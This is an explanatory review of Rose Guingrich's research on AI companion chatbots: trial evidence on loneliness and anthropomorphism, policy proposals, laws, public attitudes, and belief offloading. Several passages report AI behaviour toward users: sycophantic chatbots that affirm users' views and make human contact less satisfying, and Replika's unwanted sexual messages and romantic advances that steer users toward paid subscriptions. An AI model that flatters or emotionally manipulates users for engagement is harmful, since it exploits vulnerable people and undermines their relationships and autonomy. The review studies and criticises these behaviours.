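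The word games suggest that something like this was happening. Some participants attributed a degree of mind to the games, perhaps because they thought of them as opponents, and those who attributed more also reported a larger social impact. In the mediation analysis, this link was 0.31 for the word games and 0.30 for Replika. A crossword seems unlikely to change someone's friendships by activating their model of a human mind. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes the trial's pattern as "absent in the control condition", which is true of the full chain but not of the link between anthropomorphism and social impact.

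Desire to connect was more strongly linked to anthropomorphism in the Replika group (0.54) than in the games group (0.08). A rough test on the published rank correlations (0.40 and 0.07) gives p ≈ 0.03, so the difference is probably real. For the link between anthropomorphism and the size of the impact (0.52 and 0.33), the same test gives p ≈ 0.15. The trial better supports the finding that people who want company see more of a person in a chatbot. It offers much weaker evidence that seeing a person in it then changes their relationships, and no evidence about how they treat anyone, which nobody observed.

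### Trials that varied the chatbot

Researchers can test whether seeing a mind in a chatbot matters by randomizing how humanlike the chatbot is. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of an openly available AI model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm, personal and relationship-seeking. Then 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

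Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the relationship-seeking ones raised people's impression that AI seems conscious by 11 points out of 100 and their belief that it really is conscious by 5 points. They had no discernible effect on social health, measured here as a combination of loneliness and social ties. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from -0.02 to 0.10, so any average effect was small.

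This is evidence against the idea that a more humanlike chatbot has much effect, good or bad, on people's social lives within a month. It does not refute Guingrich and Graziano's theory. They expect some people to benefit and others to suffer, depending on how each person treats the chatbot, and such effects could cancel out in an average. The manipulation also changed the chatbot's warmth and humor, not just its apparent mind.

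Kirk and colleagues' results on attachment are less reassuring than the comparison with Wordle. Relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month even as the chatbot's appeal faded. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The Replika trial had no measure that could have detected this.

An agreeable chatbot may do subtler harm. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal dilemmas with an AI. Those who talked to an AI that affirmed their views were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they did not spend less time with people. The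 difference in satisfaction was 0.20 standard deviations, which a trial with 78 people per group would usually miss.

### Other trials of chatbot use

The four-week trial reported by Fang had 981 participants, far more than the Replika trial, but no group without AI. Everyone used ChatGPT, by text or in one of two voices, and talked about personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The assigned conditions made no significant difference. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks, but without a non-AI group we can't tell whether they would have fallen anyway. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. These links were small, and loneliness may have led to the longer use.

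*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, 2025) describes a five-week study of 149 people. An active group of 89 was encouraged to use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot for social and emotional conversations, while the other 60 used AI and the internet as usual. In the active group, attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points and perceived empathy by 26. According to Guingrich and Graziano, dependency did not rise, and the active group came to like spending time with other people more. Because the comparison group could also use AI, the study does not show the effect of encouraging social use compared with no AI use.

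Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues got a more favorable result than the Replika trial. They found that AI companions reduce loneliness more than other common technologies do, and as much as talking to a person, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's notice of a research seminar. Both results could hold if a chatbot relieves loneliness briefly without changing how lonely someone generally is. Kirk and colleagues' data suggest this is possible. Their participants felt better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but the boost shrank over the weeks and did not improve their emotional health.

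### People who already use AI

All these trials gave people a chatbot or told them how to use one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw people in person more often. Some participants said they asked family or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT.

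Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who used it more each day. If AI gradually takes over the small requests that bring people into contact, a three-week trial of a new app will not detect it. But these people mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Participants also knew which group they were in, and 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Both could have skewed the comparison.

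The longest study of companion users is observational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* (2026) and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being through less contact with people. Unlike the Replika trial, this study followed people who had chosen their chatbot, and it gave any effects a long time to develop. But without random assignment, it cannot show which caused the other. Paying some companion users to stop for a few weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users, would be one way to find out.

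## Her recommendations and public statements, 2024 to 2026

Guingrich made policy recommendations well before she published the trial. Most of them come from the 2024 article on carry-over effects, in which she and Graziano consider what society should do if people's treatment of AI changes how they treat one another. In interviews since then, she has talked less about users who mistreat chatbots and more about how chatbots and the companies behind them affect users.

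### Rules for how people treat AI

Guingrich and Graziano think moral protection for humanlike AI is worth considering even if the AI has no inner life, because people who practice cruelty on a chatbot may become crueler to other people. Immanuel Kant gave a similar reason for being kind to animals. But Guingrich and Graziano call regulating how people treat AI a "non-starter". They think no legislature would pass a law that could jail someone for abusing a chatbot, and that the first politician to suggest one would lose their career.

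They also reject two older proposals for avoiding the problem. In 2010 Joanna Bryson argued that designers should keep robots simple enough that people see them only as property. In 2021 Thomas Metzinger called for a ban on developing AI that could be considered sentient. Guingrich and Graziano find such ideas outdated, since AI has kept becoming more humanlike regardless. Their objection is about feasibility and doesn't show that human likeness is safe. On their own theory, human likeness lets behavior toward chatbots carry over to people, so insulting a less humanlike chatbot should do less damage. But people would also lose the good habits that Guingrich and Graziano hope a humanlike chatbot can teach.

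Guingrich and Graziano would rather have developers build AI that discourages abuse and models considerate behavior. Their example is Apple's voice assistant, Siri, which in 2010 answered a sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could". After complaints, Apple changed the reply to "I will not respond to that". A user who gets no reaction should have less reason to repeat the insult. However, they cite no evidence that the new reply made anyone more polite, to Siri or to people.

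In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted a rule banning users from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from November 12, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban covers only extreme cases and does not apply to ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research. A company can set such a rule for its own customers far more easily than a legislature can pass a criminal law. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, but Guingrich and Graziano's argument does not depend on whether they do.

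Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because telling models during training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control. That objection is about training, so it has little bearing on rules for users. His 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, is more relevant because in it he warned that many people would come to believe AI is conscious and campaign for its rights.

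A chatbot that objects to insults may well encourage that belief, because it acts like someone who has been insulted. If Guingrich and Graziano are right about schemas, its objections could reduce abuse but make the abuse that remains more likely to carry over to how users treat people. Developers could reduce this risk by having the chatbot decline to continue without claiming to be hurt, as Siri now does.

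### Testing chatbots before release

The most ambitious proposal in the 2024 article is an agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It would study how to build AI that encourages considerate behavior. Before releasing a new system, a developer might have to test it on groups of people, measure the short-term and long-term psychological effects, and show that it does no harm. Guingrich and Graziano argue that because so many people talk to AI, even a subtle effect on each user could shift social norms worldwide.

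Their own trial could reliably detect only medium-sized effects. A regulator concerned about a small effect on millions of users would need several times as many participants. Kirk and colleagues' much larger trial showed that this is feasible, but even a trial of that size could miss a rare but catastrophic harm, such as a chatbot encouraging someone to attempt suicide. Drug regulators face the same problem and continue to monitor medicines after approval.

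Unlike medicines, chatbots also change through updates. In 2023, Luka altered many users' relationships by removing erotic content from Replika, and a regulator would have to decide which updates like this require a new trial. It would also have to choose what to measure, because a product could pass on one measure and fail on another. In Guingrich's trial, the participants who saw the most human qualities in Replika thought it had helped their relationships more, but they did not score higher on the social health scale.

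### Handing users back to people

In the paper on their 2023 survey, Guingrich and Graziano advised that a companion chatbot should steer a user toward people once it has partly met the user's social need. They also expressed doubts about bans.

Guingrich repeated the advice in a May 2025 interview with The Epoch Times for *AI Friends Are Not Your Friends, Here's Why* (Allbert, 2025). "The goal should be to build comfort, then hand users off to real people," she said. She recommended that users decide what they want from a chatbot before they start, limit their time with it and schedule a follow-up in the real world. She also described a participant in her trial who contacted a human therapist after three weeks of encouragement from Replika, but added, "We don't know causality."

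The trial tentatively supports the idea of a handoff. After one and two weeks, Replika users wanted company somewhat more than the word-game players did. If that result holds up, a chatbot could suggest calling a friend when the user would like to talk to one. But the trial did not test such suggestions, and users might ignore them.

A week later, in Science Friday's *What Does It Mean To Have A Chatbot Companion?* (2025), Guingrich said that chatbots make many people less lonely in the short term. She said that in the long term, talking to a chatbot will replace talking to people unless feeling less lonely leads users to seek others out. Her own trial found no such reduction in loneliness, so her short-term claim rests more on research like that of De Freitas and colleagues.

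Another guest, the science journalist David Adam, responded to a listener who used ChatGPT as a father figure. Adam pointed out that a father has his child's interests at heart, while a chatbot belongs to a company that wants to make a profit. Guingrich replied that many people have relatives or friends who do not have their best interests in mind. She asked whether, without ChatGPT, the listener would find a person to talk to or just scroll through social media. The answer matters for judging harm, because an hour with a chatbot harms a lonely person much less if it replaces scrolling than if it replaces a call to a friend.

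### Why companies may not follow the advice

If a companion chatbot succeeds in directing its users to other people, the company behind it may lose them as customers. Guingrich told Science Friday that companion chatbots occasionally steer users toward a paid subscription, including through romantic advances. In the trial's conversations, some people never saw such advances, which tended to appear when someone gave little input, such as repeatedly answering only "yes" or "no."

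The host also asked about hundreds of app-store reviews that complained of unwanted sexual messages from Replika. Guingrich said that its developers would probably call this a bug, but that it would be a problem if they had designed the messages to sell the premium version.

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) see manipulation as part of how these products turn intimacy into something to sell. They draw on Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that gets in the way of the good life it seems to promise. If they are right, advice to designers will not achieve much while companies earn more from users who stay. Guingrich has not explained how a company could profit from sending users away, but she does not rely on goodwill alone. In 2024 she and Graziano worried that the public depended entirely on the good intentions of industry leaders. On Science Friday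 she called for regulation, boundaries and "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke bad responses so that developers can fix the cause, and said that AI is advancing too fast for policy to keep up.

In an interview with All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit where she was a fellow, Guingrich said she wanted to act as a bridge between academia, industry and policy. She founded Ethicom, a consulting initiative that offers tools and information for responsible AI, and hosts the podcast *Our Lives with Bots* with Angy Watson. In her PRISM interview, she called for a field of psychology devoted to human-AI interaction. She also predicted that more people will attribute consciousness to AI once humanoid robots become common.

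Guingrich and Watson are among the 30 contributors to All Tech Is Human's *AI Companions: Community Reflections and Multistakeholder Recommendations*, which David Ryan Polgar and Leah Ferentinos led. Its recommendations go further than Guingrich's own published proposals:

- Companions should support human relationships, periodically encourage contact with people, and never make claims such as "I'm the only one who understands you".
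- The law should prohibit emotional manipulation for engagement or profit. When a user is grieving, in crisis or using the chatbot obsessively, it should not respond with more intimacy.
- Companies should collect as little data as possible, keep it briefly and ask for explicit consent before using it for anything else.
- Developers and platforms should have clear responsibility for harm, with independent audits and a way for users to seek redress.

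These recommendations conflict with part of the 2024 article, in which Guingrich and Graziano praised chatbots for never tiring and for not disappearing when a user is sad. The All Tech Is Human document treats "I'll always be here for you" as a warning sign, and many of the people surveyed for it feared that companions that never cause friction would make users less tolerant of real relationships. Constant availability could help someone rehearse a difficult conversation, but it could also make it easier to avoid having that conversation. Guingrich was one of 30 contributors and may not agree with every line, but the document's concern that companions could replace people matches what she said on Science Friday.

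### Laws on companion chatbots

California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and China followed with rules in 2026. The California law requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled. Companies must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. The law does not require companies to test psychological effects before release, as Guingrich and Graziano proposed, or to steer lonely adults toward other people.

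China's rules come closer to addressing Guingrich's concern about replacement. They prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence, according to Bye and Kuhlmann, and major platforms responded by removing companion features. This cut millions of users off from relationships they had built over time. The handoff Guingrich recommends is gradual and depends on the user having someone to turn to, while a sudden shutdown gives users no time to find anyone.

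Bye and Kuhlmann object that such laws presume people who relate to AI socially are deluded. Their criticism seems too strong for California's disclosure rule, which applies only where a reasonable person could be misled. But their evidence shows that people can lose something important without being confused about what it was. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, many of whom protested because the interaction had mattered to them. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that for some isolated people, the alternative to AI is silence. This is one possible answer to the question Guingrich asked on Science Friday. A law that removes the chatbot could harm those people more than the chatbot did.

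More selective rules could target the features that cause harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) approaches the problem through specific product traits. Virginia's technology commission, JCOTS, took a similar approach after legislators sent it two chatbot bills to study in 2026. The principles in its *Supplementary Report* (2026) include regulating design features rather than content, building an evidence base, and reviewing the effects of laws after they pass. Targeting features fits Guingrich and Graziano's view that regulators should focus on AI's psychological effects rather than on how humanlike it is. For instance, a regulator could forbid a chatbot from making users feel guilty when they leave, without requiring it to sound like a machine.

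### Public attitudes toward AI

Guingrich and Graziano have also studied how the US public views AI in general. People who worry about AI use "p(doom)" to mean the probability that it will cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization. For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, the two researchers surveyed 402 US adults through Prolific in June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT. They randomly assigned some participants to first talk to ChatGPT or one of two companion chatbots, Replika or Anima, for at least 10 minutes. The rest went straight to the questions.

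Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and they tended to agree somewhat more with positive statements about AI. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that participants tended to disagree that chatbots, voice assistants or robots would make good social companions, though opinions varied widely. They were also divided over whether AI should have moral rights.

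People who were more agreeable, more familiar with technology or higher in "social health" viewed AI's large-scale impact more favorably, while lonelier and more neurotic people viewed it less favorably. Social health here meant social competence, sociability and self-esteem, a third definition after those used in the 2023 survey and the trial. The people companion apps are meant to help may be more wary of AI than average, although these correlations do not show why.

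The study does not measure p(doom), which is a probability. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of destroying civilization could reasonably disagree that it "will take over the world" and still be very worried. Guingrich and Graziano describe their sample as representative, but everyone in it had signed up to take surveys online, so they may have been more comfortable with technology than most people.

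Surveys with broader questions show less optimism. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews several polls of the US public and finds that people are consistently more concerned than excited about AI, though many feel both equally. That can be true even if most people reject the most extreme fears. In All Tech Is Human's own survey of 108 people, 45.4% expected AI companions to have a net negative effect on society over the next ten years, and 13.9% expected a net positive one. The organization calls the survey non-scientific, and the respondents came from its own community, so the results can't substitute for a newer poll of the public.

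### Belief offloading

Guingrich's most recent theoretical work looks beyond relationships to how chatbots affect what people believe. "Cognitive offloading" means using something outside one's head to save mental effort, such as storing passwords on a computer. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) argue that people can hand over the work of forming beliefs in a similar way. They set three conditions for this: the AI's output must be a real cause of the person adopting the belief, the person must act on the belief or reason from it, and the belief must persist and guide them in other situations. A belief that is closely tied to many others can then change those too.

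They illustrate this with someone new to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket British supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there, and both they and others come to see them as "posh", although their own values might have led them to the cheaper Aldi.

The example is not very convincing, because a neighbor's recommendation could have had the same result. Guingrich and colleagues reply that a chatbot does more than pass on someone else's belief, since it generates and frames an idea the person would not have come up with alone. But a persuasive neighbor can do that too. Scale is a better reason to treat AI differently. Most people who use chatbots rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so a change to one of these could push millions of people's beliefs in the same direction.

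The definition also needs tightening. Guingrich and colleagues first say that all three conditions are necessary, but later write that the first two may be enough, with the third marking the point where the belief becomes stable. In an experiment, the looser version would let researchers count a belief as offloaded once someone had acted on it, while the stricter one would require them to check again weeks later.

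The paper connects these ideas to Guingrich's earlier work by arguing that humanlike features can give a chatbot considerable influence over users' beliefs. It is uncertain whether seeing a mind in the chatbot adds to this influence. If anything, the study by Colombatto and colleagues suggests that it reduces the influence.
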